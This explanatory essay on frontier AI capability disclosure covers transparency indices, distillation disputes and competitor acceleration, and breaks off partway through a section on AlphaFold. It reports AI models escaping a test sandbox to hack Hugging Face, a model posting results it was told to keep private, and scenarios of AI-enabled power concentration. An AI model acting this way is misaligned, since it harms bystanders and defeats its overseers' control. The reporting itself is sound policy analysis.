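# Disclosing what frontier AI models can do while keeping training methods and weights private

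## What developers can disclose and what they keep private

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each has to decide how much to tell the public. Capability disclosure means telling people outside the company what a model can do, without saying how the company achieved it. For example, a developer might announce that its new model finds security holes in software better than most professionals, but publish nothing about the data or algorithms behind it. Supporters of such disclosure argue that the public has a right to know what these systems can do. Critics answer that news of a capability helps competitors move faster. Both sides assume that a developer can disclose what a model does without revealing how it was built, which is truer for some kinds of information than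 for others.

### How developers make a model

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights in two broad stages. In pretraining, they have the model repeatedly predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text and code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later training turns this text predictor into something people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that human raters prefer or that pass a test, such as code that runs without a bug.

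OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 was pretrained on public and licensed data, then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI tested the model on multiple-choice exam questions before and after the second stage and found about the same average performance, so it attributed GPT-4's exam results mainly to pretraining. The full training method includes the architecture (the design of the network), data, algorithms and procedures for both stages.

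### Five kinds of information

A developer knows its own model's test results, measures of training progress, the compute used, the training method and the weights. These are listed roughly in order of how much they would help a competitor, from least to most.

Test results describe only the finished model. A rival who reads that GPT-4 answered 86.4% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, learns that such a score is possible but little about how to reach it. However, readers need some explanation of how a test was run to interpret the score. In many tests the model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions, and the same model can do better in one harness than in another.

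A common measure of training progress is log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token of text or code it has not seen. OpenAI has published such figures. Pretraining aims to reduce this kind of error, so log-perplexity reflects the training process more directly than an exam score does.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which developers count in FLOPs (floating-point operations). Anyone who knows the compute and the test results can estimate how much performance the developer gets from that compute, and so whether it has found a more efficient way to train. A rival who had the training method would know what that more efficient way was. The weights are the model itself, so anyone who has them can run and modify it without paying for the training.

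This order is a judgement, and the top two places are arguable. A company that wants a working copy today would take the weights, while a company planning its next model might prefer the method, which it could not get from the weights. Developers can release weights without disclosing the method. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable models with downloadable weights, none of which came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

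Access is separate from all five. When a company sells the use of a model through an app or a programming interface, customers send text and receive text, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Customers can learn a good deal about the model by trying it, even if the company tells them nothing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between transparency, which is public access to information, and openness, which is public access to at least the weights. The two often don't go together. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek release the weights of their flagship models but rank in the bottom half of the thirteen companies in the index, while Writer, which sells to businesses, keeps its weights private and ranks second. Access does pose one risk to private training methods, because a rival can use distillation, which means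 training its own model on another model's outputs.

Developers usually publish test results in a system card, a public report on a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. Some also set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which they must add safeguards or produce a report. A developer can show confidential evidence only to an outside reviewer, an independent organisation that tests models or inspects such evidence. It can also publish a redacted report, with the confidential passages removed.

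### The GPT-4 report

When OpenAI described GPT-3 in a 2020 research paper, it disclosed the model's size, 175 billion parameters (essentially, the weights). In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI shared less detail for research across the GPT family as the models took on more real-world work. For GPT-3.5, OpenAI published no main technical paper, and the details were scattered across research papers, product announcements and model pages.

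The GPT-4 report of March 2023 made the split between capability and method explicit. OpenAI published many test scores. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the 90th percentile of human test takers, compared with about the 10th for GPT-3.5. It reached about the 88th percentile on the law school admission test. OpenAI also published poor results, including a competitive-programming rating below the 5th percentile and a score of 30 out of 150 on a school mathematics contest. But it gave only a two-stage outline of how it made the model, and withheld the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method.

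OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding details, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but did not say which reason applied to which detail. The distinction matters because hiding a dataset from competitors protects OpenAI, while hiding a training method that people could use to cause harm protects everybody else. OpenAI said it planned to show further technical details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of publishing more.

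One chart in the report shows how finely a developer can cut. OpenAI had trained much smaller models with the same methodology and fitted a curve to their errors:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute, L is the model's final error in predicting the next token, and c is the error that would remain with any amount of compute. OpenAI fitted the curve to models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and it predicted GPT-4's final error on a body of OpenAI's own code with high accuracy. OpenAI published the chart with the compute axis rescaled so that GPT-4 sat at 1, which let readers see that the prediction had worked without showing how much compute GPT-4 had used.

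Test scores were harder to separate from training methods. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and said it had included part of that benchmark's training set in the model's pretraining data. It dropped another benchmark, BIG-bench, after discovering that portions of it had accidentally been included in the training data. Readers cannot judge a score without knowing whether the model was trained on questions from the benchmark, so the developer has to disclose something about the training data.

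### What companies disclosed in 2025

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure how much companies disclose. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers train at scale and adapt to many tasks, and frontier models are the most capable of these. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues wrote 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and compute; 30 cover the model itself and its release; and 36 cover its use after release.

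The team contacted 23 companies. Seven sent in their own reports, and the team compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then reply, which raised scores by an average of 9.71 points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14. The share of indicators that companies satisfied varied a lot by subject:

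| | Capabilities | Data acquisition | Compute | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 companies | 40% | 31% | 26% | 15% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Google | 25% | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| IBM | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Capabilities score higher, though 40% looks low for something companies advertise. That figure averages four indicators. Twelve of the thirteen companies published capability test results at release, and seven listed the abilities they had deliberately trained for. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat the tests, and no company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received 25% because they published their results but, by the index's standard, none of the supporting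 material. Wan and colleagues point to a commercial motive for publishing results, since good ones help to sell the product.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two scores are not directly comparable, so the drop is not clear evidence that companies became less open. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and deliberately made several stricter. They also scored a different set of companies. According to the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to send reports, down from 74%. This fall in participation alone would lower scores, because the reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those the team had to compile.

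Items that companies disclosed one year and withheld the next are better evidence of a retreat. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider. In 2025 both companies withheld these details. The details are minor, and naming a cloud provider in particular seems unlikely to have helped any rival much.

Some companies explained why they withheld information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said it was doing so "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged for 33 indicators that it does not publish the information. Google gave more specific reasons. It said that somebody might poison its training data if it described its sources, that the industry has no standard for reporting environmental impact, and that its costs are confidential. It also argued that a FLOP count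 and the number of parameters, combined with the architecture and a summary of the data, could give competitors an idea of its approach and might help bad actors find security weaknesses. This argument about combining information is the most serious of the stated reasons, because it applies even if no single figure is revealing on its own.

IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on data, compute and other resources, which shows that a company can publish this information and stay in business. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million. Writer, the only other company to disclose the compute for its final training run, put its own costs at $7–8 million. Companies that spend far more have more to lose by telling competitors what they did, so IBM's example is weaker evidence of what frontier developers can disclose. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive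 about the models that outside estimates rank as the most compute-intensive.

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of late November 2026. It scored models that were flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and it predates the penalties for breaking the European Union's disclosure rules.

### Models that outsiders cannot try

The index covers released models, which anybody with an account can at least test. Outsiders cannot test internal models, which a company has trained and may be using but has not released. On 24 November 2026, the news outlet Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt whether their companies' unreleased models are safe to release. Daily Sabah relayed the report's main claims, which rest on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with internal discussions. People inside the companies are reportedly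 also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to continue training new ones at all. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes the unreleased models as "far more capable" than the public ones.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a general halt to releases. OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, and Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) distinguishes these from the unreleased systems in dispute. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

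The strongest public evidence of what the internal models can do comes from mathematics, because other people can check a proof without access to the model that helped write it. The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers, produced with help from a research version of Claude. According to Exame, the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified the proof. The evidence about the size of the gap in other fields, including cybersecurity and AI research, consists largely of claims by people Axios did not name.

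## Why the public may have a claim to know what models can do

Four arguments support the view that a company owes outsiders an account of what its models can do, including models they cannot try. Voters need the information to decide on policy, secrecy can give a few people unchecked power, society needs time to prepare for new capabilities, and an unreleased model can harm people who have nothing to do with the company. A company could satisfy some of these arguments by telling a government agency, but others only by telling the public. Some also come closer than others to justifying the disclosure of training methods.

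### Democratic deliberation

Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, made the democratic argument for disclosure in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI, and Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether the bill was good. They could still write the article together because the argument doesn't assume that regulation is desirable. People who oppose regulating AI also need to know what it can do.

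Ball and Kokotajlo start from the premise that the public should settle AI policy by democratic deliberation, a belief the leading companies had said they shared. But people cannot deliberate about systems they don't know exist, and the most advanced research increasingly happens inside a few companies that rarely publish it. Ball and Kokotajlo conclude that deliberation is "simply impossible" under these conditions. They expect mistakes in both directions, since a misinformed public could pass harmful laws or fail to act when it needed to.

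Voters and legislators decide worse when their picture of the technology is out of date. Lawmakers who think AI can only help amateur hackers will write different rules from lawmakers who know that a company has a model better at hacking than most professionals. The argument for disclosure doesn't need the stronger claim that deciding without current information is impossible. That claim goes too far, since legislatures often act on partial information, and California's debated SB 1047 without knowing what the companies had in development.

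This argument requires disclosure to the public. If a company told only a government agency what its models can do, officials might make better decisions, but voters could not judge whether they had. Democracies do keep some secrets from voters, such as military plans, and let a few elected representatives oversee those secrets. But voters still know that their country has an army and roughly what its weapons can do, so they delegate only the oversight of details.

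Ball and Kokotajlo would have a company disclose that it had attained a capability, but none of the proprietary details of how. The one part of training they want disclosed is the set of goals and principles a company trains its models to follow. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" of this kind and OpenAI a "model spec". They think people have a basic democratic right to see such documents, because these systems will be used throughout the economy and government. A competitor who reads one learns what behaviour the company wants, but little about how to produce it.

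The most common objection is that the public could not use the information, and specialists often can't either. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) cites an independent analyst who studied OpenAI's published tests of whether its o1-preview model could help people make biological weapons. The analyst could not tell from the multiple-choice tests whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, adds that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, so it is hard to infer a level of risk from a score. When OpenAI published its log-perplexity figures in November 2026, experts disagreed about what they showed. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers said that a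 low score does not prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief said that different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

Most voters never read the raw evidence on any subject. Journalists, academics, unions and campaign groups read it for them and argue about it in public. The analyst who complained about the o1-preview tests, for example, could find them inadequate only because OpenAI had published them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which is mainly about how governments should explain the rules for AI, argues that disclosure alone is much less useful than information in forms people can learn to use, such as a single public register, plain language and regular public forums. The same applies to capabilities, since the sentence "this model can break into a typical company's network without human help" is more useful to a voter than a benchmark score.

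That reply leaves open how much good disclosure does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports public transparency because it exposes malpractice and lets people respond, but concedes that its effects are diffuse, indirect and often hard to measure. Nobody has shown that countries with better-informed voters end up with better AI laws, so the democratic argument rests mostly on principle.

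### Concentrated power

Ball and Kokotajlo also worried that only the companies and perhaps the top of the American government would know about the most capable systems. Kokotajlo explained the danger in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 post for the AI Futures Project. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thought there was a good chance that a company would train one before 2030, and that its leaders would hide it for some months while they used it to build even better systems. They would hide it for fear of a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down by the government. He guessed that in 2025 the public already typically heard about a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed.

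Secrecy leaves the decisions to very few people. Kokotajlo expects a few dozen employees to check whether the system is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials to decide which of the employees' concerns to take seriously. He fears that the group may wrongly conclude that the system shares its developers' goals, with too few people looking to catch the error. He also fears that the system may do exactly what the group wants, which would let its members use it to gain power over everyone else, even if they didn't start out with bad intentions. For example, executives who had made reckless decisions might worry about ending up on trial and ask the system how to prevent that.

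*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains why outsiders might not notice a company's progress. They can see it buying chips and building data centres, but improvements to its algorithms leave no comparable trace. The report's rough calculation starts from the current rate of algorithmic improvement, about threefold a year, which means that after a year a developer can reach the same performance with a third of the training compute. If a company's own AI helped raise the rate to ninefold a year, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months (9^0.5 = 3). Over nine months of secrecy, the top of Kokotajlo's range, its algorithms would become about 5.2 times as efficient (9^0.75), compared with 2.3 times at the normal rate. The ninefold figure is an illustrative assumption, and nobody has measured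 such a speed-up.

In the Apollo report, Stix and colleagues recommend that the company share internal capabilities, test results and safety measures with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies, but Kokotajlo thinks that telling only the government could make things worse. He argues that a president whom the company has briefed becomes a partner in keeping the secret and may see any later whistleblower as a traitor. The president also can't judge the technical case for safety, and will hesitate to bring in many experts because any of them might leak. Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but the Soviet Union found out anyway.

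If the danger is an alliance between a company and the executive branch, briefing the executive branch cannot be the remedy. In principle, it would be enough to tell a body independent of both that has the power to act, such as a legislature or a court. But a legislature has to debate and vote before it can act, and it can hardly do that in secret for long. In practice, then, this argument comes close to justifying public disclosure.

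People often doubt that the scenario is likely. One reader of *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that it seems to require a sudden jump in capability rather than the steady acceleration one would expect, and that such valuable technology should attract a lot of competition. If several companies stay close in capability, none of them has an unchecked advantage over the others. Kokotajlo himself acknowledges that a company could not hide AGI if training it required, for example, learning from millions of conversations with customers. These are good reasons to doubt the extreme version, but they count less against a milder one in which several competing companies all have models well ahead of anything the public has seen, because competition can limit each company's power over its rivals without revealing to anyone else what the companies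 have.

The public can know about a capability without taking it away from the company. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses AI governance systems by three conditions, all of which are necessary for accountability: outsiders must get information, they must be able to debate it with those responsible, and somebody must be able to pass judgment and impose consequences. Capability disclosure helps meet the first condition, but the other two depend on courts, legislatures and regulators.

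Kokotajlo's own proposals go well beyond capability disclosure. He wants a company to publish its best internal results on every relevant measure once its models reach a set score. He also wants companies to publish a safety case, a document explaining why they believe a model won't cause a catastrophe, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to any model still in internal use. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into examining safety cases and looking for flaws in the models. The weights and most of the training method would stay private. A safety case may have to say something about training, but Ball and Kokotajlo would let companies redact the public version.

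Kokotajlo did not always favour disclosure, because he used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder and cut corners on safety. He came to believe that they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He concedes that publication would let bad actors learn some things sooner, but expects company leaders and officials to exaggerate that cost, since foreign spies would probably know already. If he is wrong about the rivals, disclosure may give the public a check on one danger but worsen another by making companies race harder.

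### Preparation

A warning is useful if it arrives before the capability spreads. Suppose a company discovers that its model can find serious flaws in widely used software. Within months, other developers may have models that can do the same, and some may release the weights. Defenders who hear about the first model can use that time to repair their systems. Early notice also helps people plan for capabilities that aren't dangerous. A few months' warning would help an exam board that relies on essays written at home, an employer about to hire trainees for work that a model can do, and a benefits office that may face a surge in claims.

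Outsiders can't predict what a new model will be able to do, because its developers can't either. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear as the company's models got better at predicting text. Skill at cybersecurity and mathematics emerged at log-perplexity below 0.8, and nobody could have predicted that from the trend. The earliest reliable warning therefore comes from a company's own tests of a model it has already trained. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that companies should disclose capabilities closer to the time when they notice them. In 2025 some companies failed to do so even by the day of release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety test results, and in the meantime outsiders could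 not tell whether Google had run any tests.

Who needs to be warned about a model depends on what it can do. If it can explain new routes to a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and health officials can act on the warning, but most other people can't. *The Closing Window* calls for mandatory reports to governments because a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without any official knowing it existed. Software security is different because thousands of organisations, including small hospitals with old computers, have to act separately, and no list of trusted recipients could include them all. The same is true of employers and schools, so in these cases the warning has to be public.

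Defenders can mostly prepare without knowing the training method. But they would like to know how soon others will have the capability, and that depends partly on how the first company got it. A capability that came from an enormous training run will probably spread slowly, because few organisations can afford such a run, while one that came from a cheap new technique could spread in weeks once people know about the technique. The company could tell a regulator in confidence how it got the capability, or publish an estimate of when others will have it without giving the reasons.

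Attackers read public warnings too. If a company specifies which step in making a weapon its model helps with most, it tells attackers what to ask for. A description of the safeguards may show them what to get around. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, distinguish general practices for shaping a model's behaviour, which usually reveal no specific weakness, from particular filters and monitoring systems, which can reveal one. They propose that developers publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outside organisations.

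Describing a capability only in general terms answers much of the objection that disclosure helps attackers, but it may not help defenders either. A hospital that reads that a model has "significant cyber capabilities" still doesn't know what to repair. For the most dangerous capabilities, the need for time to prepare is a reason to tell specialists the details first and the public later, once the specialists have had time to act. The public can still learn early on that the capability exists. Anthropic showed that this is feasible when it disclosed a large increase in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability before any general release.

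Capability claims are also advertising, even when they are warnings. The Spanish technology site Xataka suggests in *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* that, besides serving safety, OpenAI's log-perplexity disclosure may have been meant to keep the company in the news and make it the standard that others follow. Exaggeration is particularly harmful in a warning, because people who have spent money on one false alarm may ignore the next warning.

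Leaving out bad news is probably the more common problem. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them on a public website. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the incident, and two months after the company had celebrated the same model's achievements in mathematics without mentioning any misbehaviour.

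These objections to letting companies choose what to announce and when are much weaker against a fixed schedule. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report their internal models' scores on a few public benchmarks after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The benchmarks they suggest, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, test AI research and software engineering. A company on such a schedule would have to report unremarkable or embarrassing results as well as good ones. It could still report false numbers, and the benchmarks may soon become so easy that they no longer distinguish the best models from each other.

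### Exposure to risk

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents (systems that take many steps on their own to complete a task) got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. According to Transformer, OpenAI first said the models were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards and a more capable "pre-release" model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, described the model that mainly drove the incident as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

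Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) confirms the outline. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had asked them to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, so their analysis does not cover everything that led up to the attack or followed it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face incident to a new aeroplane that crashes during a test flight and lands on people who were never passengers. An AI company's customers accept some risk in return for a service and can stop using it, but bystanders get no service and cannot opt out. People normally have a claim to know about risks that others impose on them. The incident showed that an internal model can impose such a risk, which was largely a prediction before July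 2026.

Bystanders affected by a company's internal AI systems also lack the protection that publicity gives customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies often fix problems with a released system once those problems become visible, but face no such outside pressure over an internal one. Regulation leaves the same gap, since most disclosure duties begin when a company releases a system.

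But even if OpenAI had announced in June that it had a model with exceptional hacking skills, Hugging Face would not have known that it was about to become a target. Bystanders mainly need the company to contain its models, and an inspector with legal powers can make sure of that better than an informed public can. Similarly, people who live under a flight path rely on an aviation authority to read test pilots' reports.

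Of the arguments for informing the public, exposure to risk is the one that a strong regulator could come closest to satisfying on its own, but this assumes that such a regulator exists. Transformer reports that in California the largest developers file their assessments of internal risks privately with a state office, where a single science adviser reviews them. The office cannot order a company to change anything. When oversight is that weak, public knowledge is one of the few remaining sources of pressure. Knowing about a risk also lets people respond to it, as people who live under a flight path can object to the airfield or move. Because nobody can list in advance the organisations that an escaped model might attack, a general warning has to go to everyone. Once an attack has happened, the victim immediately needs far more detail than the public does.

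Capability is only part of what bystanders would want to know. A very capable but truly isolated model may threaten them less than a weaker one with broad internet access. Charnock and colleagues list four disclosures about internal models that they would prioritise. Only one is about capability, and it would describe in broad terms how far the internal models differ from the public ones in areas such as cyberattacks. In the other three, a company would say which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it plans to respond, what safeguards it has in place, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The last comes closest to revealing the training method, but a company can report that experts review nine in ten changes without describing them.

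## How news of a capability speeds up competitors

Kokotajlo favours publication partly because he believes rivals are already racing about as hard as they can. A commenter on his April 2025 post disagreed, and expected his proposals to "leak a large number of bits" and speed up other developers considerably. The commenter said rivals would learn which research direction works, find it easier to justify and raise very large investments, and train their own models on the disclosed models' outputs.

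Some of that speed-up would come from parts of Kokotajlo's plan other than capability disclosure. Outside researchers with access to internal models could copy the models' outputs, and employees free to talk about how the company uses those models might accidentally reveal something about the training method. Published test results carry neither risk, so a critic of disclosing only capabilities has to show that competitors gain a lot just from learning that a model can do something.

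### What rivals gain from the news

At the least, a rival learns that the capability is possible. Suppose a company is considering a project that would cost $100 million and be worth $300 million if it worked. If the managers give it a 20% chance, the expected return is $60 million and they turn it down. Suppose a competitor then announces that it has done the same thing. If the managers raise their estimate to 60%, the expected return is $180 million and they go ahead. The news also helps a team that has already started, because after several failed attempts the team will look for its own mistake instead of concluding that the idea doesn't work.

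News of a capability helps competitors more when it surprises them. Information theory measures surprise in bits, and news of an event carries log₂(1/p) bits for someone who had given it probability p. A rival who thought the capability had one chance in eight of existing gets 3 bits from the announcement, while a rival who was already 90% sure gets about 0.15. When scores on a test have risen steadily for years, another score on the same trend gives competitors almost no information. A sudden jump gives them much more, but it is also what the public most needs to hear about.

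News can also point to the research direction that works. A company with eight equally promising ideas, testing them one at a time, would on average have to try four or five before it found the right one. A clue that rules out half of them cuts the average to two or three. Even news that doesn't describe the method can provide such a clue. If a new model has improved far more at mathematics than at writing, rivals may guess that its developer trained it on problems with checkable answers. If the model is slow and expensive, they may guess that it is very large or that it generates a lot of text before it answers. Anthropic cited a similar concern when it redacted a report by METR, saying that details could serve competitors as a "roadmap". A developer gives away less by saying that a model can find software flaws than by publishing its scores on thirty tests at several levels of cost.

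Announcements also help companies raise money, including rivals, who can tell investors that the technology works and that customers will want it. In March 2026, when news of powerful unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI came out within days of each other, The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) predicted that the two companies would time their strongest releases to suit their planned stock-market listings. But a company has to buy chips and find electricity for them, so money raised on today's news mostly affects models a year or more away. Investors also don't always respond by spending more. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. Kokotajlo's critic raised the related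 possibility that companies forced to share more would invest less in algorithmic secrets, but wasn't sure how far to trust that reasoning.

Pressure to respond changes what a rival wants to do rather than what it knows. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks of OpenAI launching ChatGPT in November 2022, although it had worked on the underlying technology for years. In a case like that, competition brings a release forward and may leave less time for testing, but it hardly advances the underlying research. The pressure is probably weaker when the announced model isn't on sale, since customers can't switch to it. It is also hard to detect when companies release new models constantly. GPT-5.5 came only six weeks after GPT-5.4, and Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, took the short gap as a sign of how fiercely the companies were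 already competing for business customers.

Another reader replied to Kokotajlo's critic that people in the industry and their investors basically know what is happening already. The reader added that everyone else lacks credible sources and can dismiss the rumours as hype. If that is right, the public learns much more from an official announcement than competitors do. This argument is more plausible for the existence of a capability than for the research direction that produced it, because a research team can't learn what to try next from a rumour that a company has "something big".

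### Distillation needs access to the model

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is a much more direct way for a competitor to catch up. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. To distil somebody else's, a company needs that model's answers to a great many questions, which it can't get from news that the model exists.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, of which MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are far larger:

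| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals cover such different periods that comparing them directly is misleading. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's daily average over three months. Some of the growth since February may also reflect better detection.

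These counts are Anthropic's own, and no outside body appears to have confirmed them, but the broader claim has official support. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies Of Mass AI Data Harvesting* notes that OpenAI made a similar complaint to a congressional committee in February.

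Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote a Chinese expert, Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Tian used to lead a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of buying transcripts of Claude's conversations for distillation. Anthropic supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them.

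The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a rival gained. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant improvements from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, so the gain could be large. But much of the traffic may have been used for other things, such as cleaning data or grading another model's answers.

Capability news can still help a distiller decide which model to copy. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax could do so because the model was on sale. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which was available to the general public. It might have missed some, but a small group of vetted users is much easier to watch than millions of customers.

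Keeping a model private doesn't fully protect its capabilities, because a rival can distil a weaker public model from the same company. In a June letter to lawmakers, Anthropic warned that Alibaba's distillation campaign would help Chinese companies reach "Mythos Preview-level" hacking ability sooner, Lawfare reports. Anthropic had by then counted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The warning depends on the assumption that general reasoning copied from one model carries over to hacking, which Anthropic says its experiments support. If so, rivals gain this ability because Anthropic sells access to Claude, and they would continue to gain it even if Anthropic stopped publishing test results.

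### Measuring the speed-up

To measure how much an announcement accelerated a rival, one would subtract the date when the rival matched the capability from the date when it would have done so without the news. Nobody can observe the second date. What people usually quote instead is the delay between the announcement and the rival's answer:

| Announced capability | Date | Rival's answer | Date | Delay |
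|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 30 November 2020 | RoseTTAFold preprint | mid-June 2021 | 6½ months |
| o1 | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 16 days |

A very short delay between an announcement and a rival's response suggests that the announcement did little to speed up the rival, not that announcements now speed up rivals more than they used to. No company trains a frontier model from scratch in 16 days, so a rival that responds that quickly must have done nearly all the work before it heard the news. A long delay is ambiguous, since the rival may have spent it following up the announcement or finishing a project it had already begun. Better evidence comes from what the rival had completed beforehand and what it later said it had learned from the announcement.

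### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists had tried for half a century to predict the shape from the chain. Every two years, a contest called CASP tests prediction methods on proteins whose shapes researchers have worked out but not yet published. On 30 November 2020, the organisers announced that AlphaFold 2, a system from the AI company DeepMind, had achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Predictions that score around 90 are roughly as accurate as laboratory results.

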